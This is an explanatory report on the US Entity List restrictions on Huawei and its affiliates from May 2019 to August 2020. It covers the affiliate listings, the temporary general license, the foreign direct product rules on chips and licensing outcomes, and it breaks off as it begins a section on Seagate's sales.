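# The Huawei affiliates added to the US Entity List in August 2019 and August 2020

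## The May 2019 listing and what it left open

Huawei Technologies, a company based in Shenzhen, was the world's biggest maker of telecommunications equipment when the US Commerce Department restricted its access to American technology in May 2019. The department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which nobody may supply specified items under US export jurisdiction without a license. It added 46 affiliates in August 2019 and announced another 38 in August 2020, which raised the number of listed Huawei entities from 69 to 115 and then to 153. During 2020 it also extended the license requirement to many chips made abroad. These later steps largely addressed omissions in the first listing, which had not covered some of Huawei's companies and many of the products Huawei was buying.

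### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. According to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, which is the ground BIS used for Huawei.

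An interagency group called the End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a party takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. To add a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the party has been involved in activities contrary to US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is far lower than a criminal conviction requires, and BIS does not have to show that the party mishandled American goods.

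Each entry on the list has its own license requirement and its own policy for reviewing applications. Huawei's were about as strict as the system allows. Suppliers needed a license for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. This included ordinary products not on the department's control list. BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed good reason to grant them. It also withdrew the license exceptions that exporters can otherwise use.

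A listing is narrower than a ban on doing business. In its *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2020), BIS told companies that they could still pay Huawei, accept its payments for goods they had lawfully shipped, and import its phones, but would need a license to send those phones back for repair.

The May 2019 rule named only non-US affiliates because BIS does not put US persons on the Entity List. A supplier selling to a Huawei office inside the United States therefore had to determine whether the goods would be sent abroad to a listed Huawei company.

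### Which items fall under US jurisdiction

The license requirement applies only to items "subject to the EAR". The law firm Covington described which items this covers in *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019), the day after the listing took effect. An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, is exported from it, or was produced there, even if it is now abroad. Two narrower rules cover some foreign-made items, one based on their American content and the other on the American technology used to make them.

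The content route is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign-made item is usually subject to the EAR only if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. Content is controlled if it would need a license when shipped separately to the country where the finished item is going.

Suppose a factory in Malaysia builds a $100 circuit board for Huawei in China, using $40 worth of American parts. Parts worth $20 would need a license to go to China on their own, and the other $20 worth would not. Only the first group counts, so the controlled share is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%. The board is outside the EAR, and the factory can sell it to Huawei without a license. Because American parts that don't need a license aren't counted, a board could contain many of them and still be outside the EAR. If the parts that need a license were worth $30, the share would be 30%, the board would be subject to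 the EAR, and the sale would need a license that BIS presumes it will refuse.

In some exceptions, any amount of US content is enough. Covington's examples are some encryption technology, and components in certain military and spacecraft categories when the finished item is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The technology route is the foreign direct product rule. It can bring an item with no American parts under US export controls if the item is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. Before 2020 the rule was narrow and applied only when three criteria were met, which BIS described in the Federal Register (2020): the classification of the US technology or software, the classification of the foreign-made item, and the destination country. The foreign-made item had to be one that the United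 States controlled for national security reasons, or one in those same military and spacecraft categories. An ordinary phone chip from a plant in Taiwan would normally not qualify, however much US technology went into making it.

### The May 2019 rule

BIS listed Huawei and the 68 affiliates in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), effective May 16. The affiliates were in 26 destinations, with 35 in mainland China, six in Hong Kong, and the other 27 in places ranging from Canada and Germany to Madagascar and Paraguay. Some were obvious choices, such as HiSilicon, Huawei's chip designer, and the Huawei Device companies, its phone business. Others look odder on a national security list, including a training school, a small-loan company, and two British Virgin Islands firms called Proven Glory and Proven Honour.

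To support the listing of Huawei itself, BIS cited a federal indictment in the Eastern District of New York that charged the company on 13 counts. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had knowingly caused goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without the necessary Treasury license, and that it had conspired with an Iran-based affiliate to obstruct the Treasury's sanctions office. No court had yet tested these accusations, but the "reasonable cause" standard does not require a conviction. The rule does not mention espionage, which the Trump administration raised in public and Huawei denied.

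BIS gave different reasons for listing the 68 affiliates. It found that they posed a significant risk "due to their relationship with Huawei", and it expected Huawei to use them to evade the restrictions if they stayed off the list. It did not set out what each affiliate had done. It again relied on the indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that one or more non-US affiliates had taken part in the violations and that Huawei and its affiliates had tried to hide their conduct from US law enforcement.

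The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to any foreign company that Huawei controls, and BIS did not explain why it listed only these 68 affiliates. An affiliate's absence from the list was therefore not evidence that BIS had reviewed it and found it harmless.

The rule took effect almost immediately. Only shipments under actual orders that were already on their way to a port on May 16 could go ahead under the old terms. Four days later, BIS issued a Temporary General License that let some dealings with the listed companies continue.

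### Affiliates that BIS had not named

An unlisted Huawei affiliate could generally keep receiving items subject to the EAR if it was a legally separate company. BIS calls this the legally distinct standard and explained in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) how it had worked. The restrictions on a listed company did not extend to its parents, its sister companies or its legally separate subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones, unless BIS listed them by name.

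A branch has no legal existence apart from the company it belongs to, so the restrictions on a listed company also applied to its branches, even those trading under a different name. In the 2025 document, however, BIS limited this to branches in the country under which the company appears on the list. It gave the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. That office was outside the license requirement unless BIS had listed it too, or there was information that the goods were really meant for the Chinese company. This limit is hard to reconcile with BIS's answers to exporters' questions, where the agency treats branches as part of the listed entity without mentioning the limit and tells exporters to apply a listing whatever address the listed party is using. A cautious supplier would have followed the stricter reading in those answers.

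The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in guidance that an affiliate acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a listed party was probably breaking the law by causing or abetting a violation. The same applied to an unaffiliated company acting in that role. So an American firm could sell servers to an unlisted Huawei subsidiary for the subsidiary's own use, but the subsidiary could not lawfully buy them to pass on to its listed parent.

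Those two sales can look identical from the outside. BIS encouraged suppliers who knew that a customer was related to a listed company to check that the goods would not end up with the listed company and that the customer was a separate legal entity. Anyone still in doubt could ask the agency for an advisory opinion. Covington likewise told its clients in May 2019 to use "heightened caution" with unlisted Huawei affiliates. Following this advice depends on how much a seller can find out about the inner workings of a corporate group that has strong reasons not to disclose them.

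BIS eventually came to the same view, concluding in the 2025 document that the standard did not adequately protect US interests. A listed party could set up a new foreign company, BIS would have to find it and publish another rule, and the party could then set up another company. The replacement, the Affiliates Rule, extends a listing to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until January 10, 2027.

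### Chips made outside the United States

Even if the Entity List had named every Huawei company in the world, it would not have restricted sales of chips that are not subject to the EAR.

Micron, an American memory chip maker, stopped all shipments to Huawei when the listing took effect in May 2019 and began to review the products it sold to the company. On June 25, 2019, Micron announced in its *Fiscal Q3 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2019) that "a subset of current products" was not subject to the EAR and that it had resumed shipping some orders in the previous two weeks.

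Micron had good reason to look for shipments it could resume, because Huawei was its largest customer. Chakraborty and Nellis (2019), in *Micron says some Huawei shipments resumed, shares rise*, reported that the ban had cost Micron as much as $200 million in sales in a quarter that ended on May 30, only two weeks after the listing. That was about 4% of the quarter's $4.79 billion revenue. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told them that the company had reached its conclusion by having in-house and outside lawyers read the published regulations, without help from other chipmakers or the government.

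Mehrotra would not explain the legal analysis, but it probably relied on the limits of US jurisdiction over foreign-made items. Micron had plants in Singapore, Japan and Taiwan. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, told Bloomberg that companies like Micron and Intel could continue some shipments under the de minimis rule. He added that a product made overseas from American technology came under the listing only if both the technology and the product were sensitive enough for national security controls. These two rules bring foreign-made items under US jurisdiction, but both are narrow, and a good deal of ordinary memory could fall outside them.

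The evidence about Intel is thinner. Bloomberg cited one unnamed source for the claim that Intel was selling to Huawei again. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. tech companies sidestep Trump ban to keep selling to Huawei* cited four unnamed people, who said that US chipmakers had resumed sales about three weeks earlier and that the sales were worth millions of dollars. Intel declined to comment. It is also impossible to say how much of the lost trade came back, since Micron itself could not predict how much it would ship or for how long.

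The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, said after talks with the government that it was "now clear some items may be supplied to Huawei". BIS later stated that items not subject to the EAR are not subject to the Entity List's requirements. "Sidestep" is therefore a slightly unfair word for what Micron did, because its lawyers had found products that the May rule did not cover.

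The listing still hurt where these sales were legal. Wolf pointed out that a supplier could ship a boxed chip from Taiwan to China but could not follow it with software updates, repair advice or installation help from Silicon Valley, which in his experience was a significant handicap. Some officials were nonetheless annoyed. People familiar with the internal discussions told Bloomberg that national security hawks in the administration had misread the existing rules and expected the listing to hurt Huawei much more. Wolf also noted that the Commerce Department could change which foreign-made items its rules covered without going to Congress. BIS did so for Huawei in May 2020.

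### Huawei as purchaser or intermediary

The last gap was in the wording of the EAR. The relevant section required a license for shipments "to" a listed entity, but a listed company can take part in a deal without being the final recipient. It may be the purchaser of equipment delivered to someone else, or an intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, that handles goods in transit. BIS acknowledged in *Clarification of Entity List Requirements for Listed Entities* (2020) that the section had not explicitly addressed those roles.

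Huawei could order American test equipment and have the seller deliver it to an unlisted contract manufacturer, which would use it to build Huawei's products. Huawei would have chosen the equipment, the seller and the destination, but on a literal reading nothing would have gone "to" Huawei. BIS was concerned that in such arrangements a forwarder, who has physical access to the goods, might divert them, and that a purchaser may control the whole transaction, including who finally receives the goods.

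BIS maintained that it had always meant to cover these cases. Since September 2008, its notices adding companies to the list had typically included a sentence applying the license requirement wherever a listed party acts as "purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee, or end-user". But that sentence was in the background section of each notice, not in the regulation, and the May 2019 notice listing Huawei omitted it. Another part of the EAR also weakened BIS's position. The rules for the Unverified List, which covers parties whose use of US goods BIS has been unable to check, expressly applied to any listed "party to the transaction". The Entity List section lacked those words, so a seller could have argued that it applied more narrowly.

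BIS cited no case of Huawei or anyone else relying on that argument, so the weakness may have been more theoretical than practical. The agency rewrote the section in August 2020 to cover all four roles.

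## August 2019: 46 more affiliates and the temporary license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) added 46 more non-US Huawei affiliates to the list, three months after the first listing. The rule took effect on August 19 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Also on August 19, BIS extended and rewrote the Temporary General License, which had eased the restrictions imposed by the May listing.

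### The 46 affiliates

Twenty-two of the 46 affiliates were in mainland China and 24 were in other countries. BIS put 19 of the Chinese affiliates in Huawei's entry and gave separate entries to the other three and to all 24 foreign affiliates. It also moved three Chinese affiliates that had been listed separately in May into Huawei's entry, bringing the total there to 22.

The 46 new affiliates were in China and 22 other destinations, with two each in Italy and Britain. The rule's total of 25 destinations also includes Belgium and Brazil, where BIS only updated the addresses of companies it had listed in May. The law firm Wilson Sonsini mistakenly told clients that the 46 affiliates were in 25 countries, as did Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 46 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019).

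Most of the foreign names look like Huawei's national sales companies, such as Huawei Technologies (Australia), Huawei Denmark and Huawei Technologies De Mexico. Some of these are surprising omissions from the first round in May, when BIS listed Huawei companies in Paraguay and Madagascar but none in India or France.

BIS also listed Huawei's research institutes in Milan, Beijing, Xi'an, Chengdu and Hangzhou, a materials laboratory in Shenzhen, and the Centre for Integrated Photonics, a British developer of optical components near Ipswich. It added two more units of the chip designer HiSilicon, after listing three companies with that name in May. It also added Huawei Marine Networks, an undersea cable business that Huawei later sold.

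Some of the Chinese additions may have had little legal effect. A name like "Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. Beijing Research Institute" suggests a division of the parent company, and the May restrictions already applied to any Chinese unit that was not legally distinct from it. BIS said it revised Huawei's entry to help exporters identify the listed entities more easily. For a division, the main benefit of the listing may have been to give suppliers a name and address to check orders against. Some addresses are more useful for this than others. The one for Huawei Cuba is simply "Cuba", while the Costa Rican company's is behind a Burger King in San José.

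BIS again justified the listings by citing the risk that Huawei would use the affiliates to evade the restrictions, and again did not describe what any of them had done. The license terms were the same as in May, including the presumption of denial and the exemption for goods already on their way to a port under actual orders. BIS expected the rule to lead to about 400 more filings, a category that includes license applications.

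The U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) attributed the additions to "a routine review of all Entity Listings". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told Fox Business, in *US gives Huawei another 90 days to buy from American suppliers*, that listing more entities would make it harder for Huawei to get around the sanctions. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Bajak (2019), in *Trump Administration Gives Smaller Wireless Companies More Time to Cut Off Huawei*, that the additions probably reflected further research into Huawei's purchasing around the world. All three explanations could be true together, even if BIS had not caught any of the 46 affiliates diverting goods.

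Huawei objected the same day. In a statement printed in Computer Weekly's *Huawei to US*, the company called the decision "politically motivated" because of its timing and said it had nothing to do with national security. Huawei demanded to be removed from the list and argued that suppressing its business would not help the United States achieve technological leadership. The political charge had some basis, since Bajak reported that President Trump had shown he was willing to use the sanctions as a bargaining chip in the trade war with China, and that some officials seemed inclined to do the same. This is a reason to doubt the timing, but the restrictions did have a gap for unlisted affiliates.

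### A sale to Huawei Sweden

Suppose a factory in Ohio makes connectors and sells them to Huawei Sweden in Kista, Stockholm. The connectors are subject to the EAR because they are made in the US, but they are not sensitive enough to require a license for export to Sweden.

In early August 2019 the supplier can ship the goods if Huawei Sweden is a separate company and is not buying for a listed one. Wilson Sonsini advised suppliers in this position to ask the unlisted buyer for an assurance that the goods were not meant for a listed company.

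From August 19, the same sale requires a license, which BIS reviews under a presumption of denial. The requirement applies solely because a party to the sale is now listed, not because the connectors have become more sensitive. A box already on a truck to the port under an actual order can continue to Stockholm, but one still in the warehouse can't ship without a license.

If Huawei Sweden instead wants a memory chip from a plant in Taiwan, and the chip is outside the EAR under the rules of the time, the chipmaker can sell it to Huawei Sweden or any of the other 45 affiliates both before and after August 19.

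This gap was large. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Bajak that the sanctions did not cover most of the continuing shipments of American semiconductors to China. Shares in Intel, Qualcomm and Micron rose after the August 19 announcement, but this is weak evidence about the new listings because Commerce extended the temporary license in the same announcement.

### What the temporary license allowed

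The Temporary General License was an exception for people who already depended on Huawei equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it on May 20, 2019, initially for 90 days, and it allowed four kinds of dealing with the listed companies without an individual license:

- maintaining and supporting existing networks and equipment, under contracts signed on or before May 16, 2019
- supporting existing Huawei phones, if the model was available to the public by that date
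- telling Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products, as part of research needed to keep existing networks reliable
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognized international bodies

For these activities, the license restored the rules that had applied before the listing, so an item that had needed a license to go to China in early May still needed one. The license also excluded any transaction involving Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria, so Huawei Cuba gained nothing in practice when BIS extended the license to the 46 new affiliates in August.

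The clearest American beneficiaries of the license were small rural carriers that had built their networks with Huawei equipment. Ross said in August that they needed more time to "wean themselves off" it. When the license came up for renewal again in November, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019) warned that without an extension, customers in some of the most remote parts of the country would "be left in the dark". BIS extended the license five times, to November 18, 2019, and then to February 16, April 1, May 15 and August 13, 2020.

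Anything beyond these activities needed an individual license. In July 2019 BIS had indicated that it would approve applications that raised no national security concerns, but on August 19 Ross said that it had not granted any. By November he counted about 290 requests, according to Leonard and King (2019), and the department had begun sending approvals and notices of intent to deny. The presumption of denial was therefore not absolute, though it remained the formal policy for every listed Huawei company.

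### The August 2019 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the license when extending it in August. It added tablets, smart watches, mobile hotspots and home networking equipment to the permission for phones. It narrowed the permission for networks to exclude general-purpose computers and equipment for general business purposes, such as chipmaking machinery. The license did not allow software fixes to improve the original product's capabilities.

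In September, BIS published guidance that distinguished maintenance from expansion. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, a supplier could help a carrier debug its network, replace a defective part or upgrade equipment to maintain capacity, but could not help it expand capacity or replace equipment that had reached the end of its life.

Covington noted that the original text had left it unclear whether suppliers could support Huawei's own equipment as well as its customers' networks. BIS now defined a "fully operational network" as one that a third party, such as a phone company, runs for its own customers. This definition suggests that suppliers could not support Huawei's internal systems, but Baker McKenzie wrote that the September guidance still did not settle the question.

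BIS also dropped the permission for 5G standards work, arguing that existing rules were sufficient because publicly available information is not subject to the EAR. But companies that develop standards also exchange unpublished technology, and BIS warned that disclosing it to a listed Huawei company would require a license. In June 2020, BIS partly reversed itself with a separate rule that let companies release less sensitive technology to members of standards organizations, including listed Huawei companies, to help develop or revise a standard.

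The most demanding change was to the statement explaining why a transaction qualified. Under the May version, the exporter wrote and kept this statement. From August, the exporter had to obtain it from the listed Huawei company receiving the goods before shipping anything. Someone with authority to bind the Huawei company had to sign it. The statement had to list the items, their export classifications and the quantities of any physical goods, and identify the specific permission that applied. For network support, Huawei also had to supply proof that it had signed the underlying contract by May 16, 2019. One statement could cover repeated shipments of the same items if the exporter kept a log.

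Baker McKenzie described the change as a significantly higher compliance burden. It was also a slightly odd safeguard, since BIS was relying on statements from companies it expected to help Huawei evade the rules. It did have some value for enforcement, because each Huawei company had to promise to give US officials its records on request, and a named person would have signed any false statement.

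### The end of the license and footnote 2

In March 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether it should keep extending the license. It received 25 comments, which it discussed in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). Thirteen came from companies and major trade associations, all of which wanted the license to continue. The other twelve came from individuals or anonymous writers who were highly critical of Huawei, the Chinese government, the license or the Commerce Department, and who pressed the agency to remove the license immediately.

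The businesses mostly supported the goal of removing Huawei equipment from American networks, but said it would take time and money. Commenters such as the Rural Wireless Association said that as many as a quarter of US rural carriers used Huawei equipment. Congress had authorized $1 billion to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, but the work was technically difficult, and carriers preferred to keep older systems running until they were due for replacement. Almost all the businesses also said COVID-19 was straining networks and budgets. Many asked for a permanent license, or at least for longer extensions of three to 18 months.

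BIS agreed with the businesses that the license had helped the transition away from Huawei and that repeated short extensions were a burden. But it had never meant all of the permissions to be permanent, and it refused to extend them to equipment newer than May 2019 because that would weaken the pressure to find other suppliers. It rejected the critics' claim that the license had undermined national security.

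The license expired on August 13, 2020, and BIS deleted it from the regulations four days later. It had helped rural carriers and, Digital Trends reported, allowed Google to send Huawei Android updates for its older phones. Huawei told Android Authority (2020) that the expiry would have "no impact" on existing phones and promised to keep providing software and security updates.

BIS made one of the permissions, on security research, permanent by adding footnote 2 to the Entity List entries of Huawei and every listed affiliate. Under the footnote, nobody needs an Entity List license to give these companies information about security vulnerabilities in items that Huawei or its affiliates own, possess or control. The disclosure must be part of ongoing research critical to keeping existing networks and equipment reliable, and the networks must be run by third parties for their customers.

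This addressed only part of businesses' security argument. Several commenters had warned that devices could go without patches, and one said that Huawei, software developers and network operators create and test patches together. Footnote 2 covers information about a flaw, but not the software that fixes it. An American engineer who finds a flaw in a phone company's Huawei router can report it to Huawei without a license, but if the engineer's employer writes a patch that is subject to the EAR, it needs a license to send the patch to Huawei.

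## May to August 2020: the rule on foreign-made chips and its expansion

By 2020 Huawei was using its own processors in most of its phones. Nikkei Asia's *Huawei turns to mobile chip rivals to beat US pressure* put the share at 75%, up from 45% in 2016. HiSilicon designed the processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's biggest contract chipmaker, produced the most advanced ones. The 2019 listings had not stopped this supply, but BIS restricted it with a rule that took effect on May 15, 2020. BIS rewrote the rule three months later, after Huawei had turned to chips from other designers.

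### The rule of May 15

BIS kept the ordinary foreign direct product rule and added a special version for Huawei that applied regardless of the type of item or the destination country. The special version depended on the item's connection to American technology and on whether the supplier knew the item was destined for a listed Huawei company. BIS marked those companies by adding footnote 1 to the Entity List entries of Huawei and the 114 affiliates listed by then.

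The American technology no longer had to be especially sensitive. BIS's Federal Register notice listed 16 control categories of technology and software for electronics, computers and telecommunications. Half of them are low-level categories that the ordinary rule does not cover.

The special version covered anything Huawei itself had produced or developed with technology or software in those categories. BIS gave the example of a chip design that Huawei creates with electronic design automation software, the programs engineers use to lay out circuits. The software had to be subject to the EAR but did not have to be American. The law firm Skadden pointed out in *Commerce Department's New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020) that one listed Huawei company would need a license to share such a design with another.

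The rule also covered chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's designs if the plant, or a machine essential to production, was a direct product of US technology or software in the 16 categories. Testing machines counted as essential.

Suppose HiSilicon designed a phone processor and ordered it from TSMC, which made and tested the chips on machines derived from American technology. TSMC would need a license to deliver the chips because the design was Huawei's, the machines met the rule's criteria, and TSMC knew who the customer was. HiSilicon could not avoid this by switching to design software from outside the United States, because the rule applied to the finished chip whether or not the design was subject to the EAR.

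A supplier also could not avoid the rule by declining to ask questions. The EAR's definition of knowledge, quoted in White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*, includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, according to Fortune (2020). TSMC could still deliver chips that had entered production before May 15 if they shipped by September 14, 2020. BIS gave no such grace period for designs and other items that Huawei had developed itself, except for shipments already at the dock or on their way.

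### Chips from other designers

The May rule covered a chip only if Huawei was involved in designing it. If another company designed a chip, TSMC could make it on the same American machines, and the designer could sell it to Huawei without a license under this rule.

BIS probably left this gap knowingly. Skadden understood that BIS had considered broader changes that could have affected other chip companies, but had not won enough support for them from the White House or other agencies, notably the Defense Department.

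The obvious alternative supplier was MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, had said in March, before the rule, that the company could still buy from MediaTek and from UNISOC, a Chinese designer, if the United States cut off its access to contract manufacturers. Within a week of the rule, unnamed sources told Nikkei Asia that Huawei was in talks with both. MediaTek already supplied chips for Huawei's cheaper 4G phones, and Huawei now wanted MediaTek's better 5G chips too. One source said Huawei was asking for three times its usual volume, and that MediaTek was checking whether it had enough staff.

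Chinese media later reported an order for 120 million chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek seeks licence to supply Huawei amid US sanctions*, but neither company confirmed the figure. Apple Daily's *MediaTek denies helping Huawei circumvent US sanctions* (2020) reported that MediaTek denied it would help Huawei get around the sanctions by obtaining chips for it. MediaTek could legally sell Huawei its own standard chips, however, so the denial does not show how many it sold.

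Analysts told Nikkei Asia that buying the same chips as Oppo and Xiaomi would make Huawei's phones less distinctive. However, the loss in quality might have been modest. TSMC also made MediaTek's chips, and Fortune (2020) judged in August that MediaTek could offer Huawei chips nearly as sophisticated as those it was used to.

The arrangement also annoyed American chipmakers. Qualcomm, MediaTek's larger US rival, needed a license to supply Huawei. It was lobbying for one and warned that the ban could cost US companies a market worth $8 billion.

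According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, another gap allowed Huawei to buy chips through a distributor if the original seller did not know where they would end up.

### The rewrite of August 17

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the link to Huawei's designs on August 17, 2020. From then on, a chip from a foreign plant with the relevant American-derived equipment could fall under the rule "no matter from whose design" the plant made it. The 16 technology categories stayed the same. A supplier needed a license if it knew that either of these was true:

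- the item would go into a part, component or piece of equipment that a listed Huawei company produces, buys or orders, or would help to develop or produce one
- a listed Huawei company was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end-user

The rule therefore no longer applied only to items on their way to Huawei. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* warned that a standard product could need a license because it was going into something Huawei would later order, even if Huawei never took delivery.

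The table compares the two versions of the rule. In each case a foreign plant makes the chip with equipment the rule covers, the chip is not subject to the EAR for any other reason, and the seller knows of Huawei's role.

| Sale | May 15 version | August 17 version |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes a chip to HiSilicon's design and delivers it to Huawei | Needs a license, because the design is Huawei's | Needs a license, because Huawei is a party to the sale |
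| A non-US designer such as MediaTek sells Huawei a standard chip | No license | Needs a license, because Huawei is the purchaser |
| The designer sells the standard chip to a module maker, which builds it into a module for Huawei | No license | Needs a license, because the chip goes into a component that Huawei has ordered |

BIS also wanted to stop Huawei from using a foundry's design rules, the specifications a chip layout must meet before a particular plant can manufacture it. Foundries had developed some of these rules with American technology, and BIS said Huawei was trying to use them for chips that had not been subject to the EAR. BIS added that unfinished wafers also count as foreign-made items, so a foreign plant can't avoid the export rule by selling them to Huawei.

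Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended the change by telling Fox Business, in remarks carried by NDTV, that the May restrictions on Huawei had "led them to do some evasive measures" and that the company was "going through third parties". If he meant purchases from designers like MediaTek, "evasive" is a harsh word for sales that his own department's rule had allowed. BIS also gave a commercial reason. Public comments had identified ways for Huawei to keep buying foreign chips made with American technology, which put sellers of comparable chips subject to the EAR at a disadvantage. The Commerce Department described its aim as restricting foreign chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips".

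The August rule only partly closed the distributor gap. A distributor who knows that Huawei is the buyer needs a license, but a chipmaker who doesn't know this, and hasn't ignored warning signs, can still sell to the distributor without one. Lawfare, however, concluded that the rule closed this gap along with the one for standard chips.

### The deadline and the 5G threshold

Suppliers whose chips BIS had just brought under the rule could deliver goods that had entered production before August 17 only until September 14, the deadline BIS had set in May for Huawei's own designs. MediaTek therefore had four weeks to finish Huawei's orders, compared with about four months for TSMC.

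MediaTek's shares fell about 10% the next day, although the company expected no material effect on its short-term operations (CnTechPost, *MediaTek responds to US escalation of Huawei ban*, 2020). By August 28, it had applied for a US license to keep supplying Huawei, according to a spokesperson (Mo, *MediaTek Seeks License to Supply Microchips to Huawei*, 2020).

In a note to footnote 1, BIS promised case-by-case review of license applications for foreign-made items that could support telecom systems and devices "at only below the 5G level", such as 4G equipment. For everything else, including ordinary American goods, the formal policy remained a presumption of denial. The wording is slightly at odds with the aim of equal treatment, because it gives a chip for 4G equipment a better chance of approval if it comes from a foreign plant than if it comes from an American one.

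### Industry's objections

BIS received eleven comments on the May rule. Several companies and associations had asked for a narrower rule, but the August version was broader in most respects.

In the clearest example, one commenter explained that several companies usually contribute to a chip's design and asked BIS to exclude products that Huawei had not wholly or mainly developed, or for which it had only supplied specifications. BIS agreed that Huawei's share of a design was hard to determine, so it made the rule cover these products regardless of that share.

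Others complained that they could not look so deeply into their customers' supply and design chains. Under the August version, they no longer had to investigate who had designed what. But a chip seller now had to consider what its customer would build and whether Huawei would order it, which may be harder to find out. On how much checking was required, BIS referred companies to the definition of knowledge and its existing guidance on knowing one's customer.

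An association proposed exempting older technology, such as analog and radio chips made on 28-, 65- and 130-nanometer processes. These are far less dense than the latest chips, and the association considered them much less critical to security. BIS replied that the government had already considered a technology threshold and wanted to review every transaction, as it did with American goods. BIS also counted as "essential" to production any equipment in the 16 categories that a plant uses at any stage, from product engineering to quality assurance.

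Another commenter asked BIS to confirm that it would license low-sensitivity American products if Huawei could easily buy equivalents abroad. BIS declined, citing the presumption of denial. It argued that foreign products would now face the same policy, so American sellers would no longer be at a disadvantage. BIS also refused to extend the May rule's shipping deadline to November 15, because only one commenter had asked for this and BIS had consulted many producers before setting the original deadline.

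### Listed companies as purchasers and intermediaries

On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the separate rule that reworded the Entity List requirement to cover purchasers and intermediate consignees. Unlike footnote 1, the rule applied to every company on the Entity List, including those added later.

Footnote 1 brings more foreign-made items under US jurisdiction, while the rule on purchasers and intermediaries concerns items that are already subject to the EAR. Under the second rule, when a Chinese university on the Entity List orders an American microscope for delivery to an unlisted laboratory, the seller needs a license if the university's entry covers that kind of item. The rule does not apply if the university orders a Japanese microscope that is outside the EAR.

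BIS expected the change to add no more than 25 license applications a year across the whole list. If that estimate was right, most exporters had already been following the stricter reading.

### Licenses for Huawei

The August rule let BIS refuse more exports, but BIS still granted 113 Huawei licenses between November 9, 2020 and April 20, 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The licenses covered more than $61 billion of goods and made up about 70% of the applications BIS received. BIS denied two applications and returned 48 without action.

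Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used the $61 billion figure in a letter included in the committee's *McCaul Demands Clarification on Huawei Licensing Policy* (2023). He argued that BIS was refusing few if any applications. Denials were rare, but he overlooked the applications BIS had returned, which also left suppliers without permission to ship.

The dollar figure is also a poor measure of what Huawei received. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that a license usually lasts four years, that exporters estimate its value in advance, and that they leave many licenses partly unused. A license may also cover goods that never reach the listed company. For example, an American firm needs a license to supply test equipment to a foreign factory that makes parts for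 Huawei, even though the equipment stays in the factory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) attributes a steep rise in the value of Huawei applications to the August rule, which extended to foreign-made consumer goods that BIS had not previously claimed jurisdiction over. The items BIS approved included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors for tablets.

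The same document gives totals for all listed Chinese parties from 2018 to 2023. BIS approved 67% of the applications but only 38% of their value ($335 billion out of $880 billion), so the approved applications were smaller on average than the rest. Huawei and SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, accounted for much of the growth in applications, but these totals don't separate Huawei's results from those of other companies.

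Some approvals mattered commercially. International Trade Insights (2023) listed 4G products, Wi-Fi 6 and 7 products and some cloud computing items among those BIS had been licensing, and reported that the agency had stopped granting Huawei licenses. Existing licenses remained in use, however. Huawei bought more than 40 million chipsets from Qualcomm in 2023, according to Fierce Network's *Intel and Qualcomm hit by latest mobile Huawei export ban*. Qualcomm's license covered older 4G chips, and Intel could supply some laptop and server processors. Both companies lost licenses in 2024, after BIS had allowed Huawei to buy American-designed phone chips for more than three years. BIS said that July that it had revoked eight Huawei licenses since the start of the year.

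### The Seagate penalty

Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, kept selling to Huawei without a license after August 2020. The drives were Seagate's own products, made in foreign plants, so the May version of the rule would not have covered them. The August version covered them if the plants used essential equipment derived from the listed American technology.

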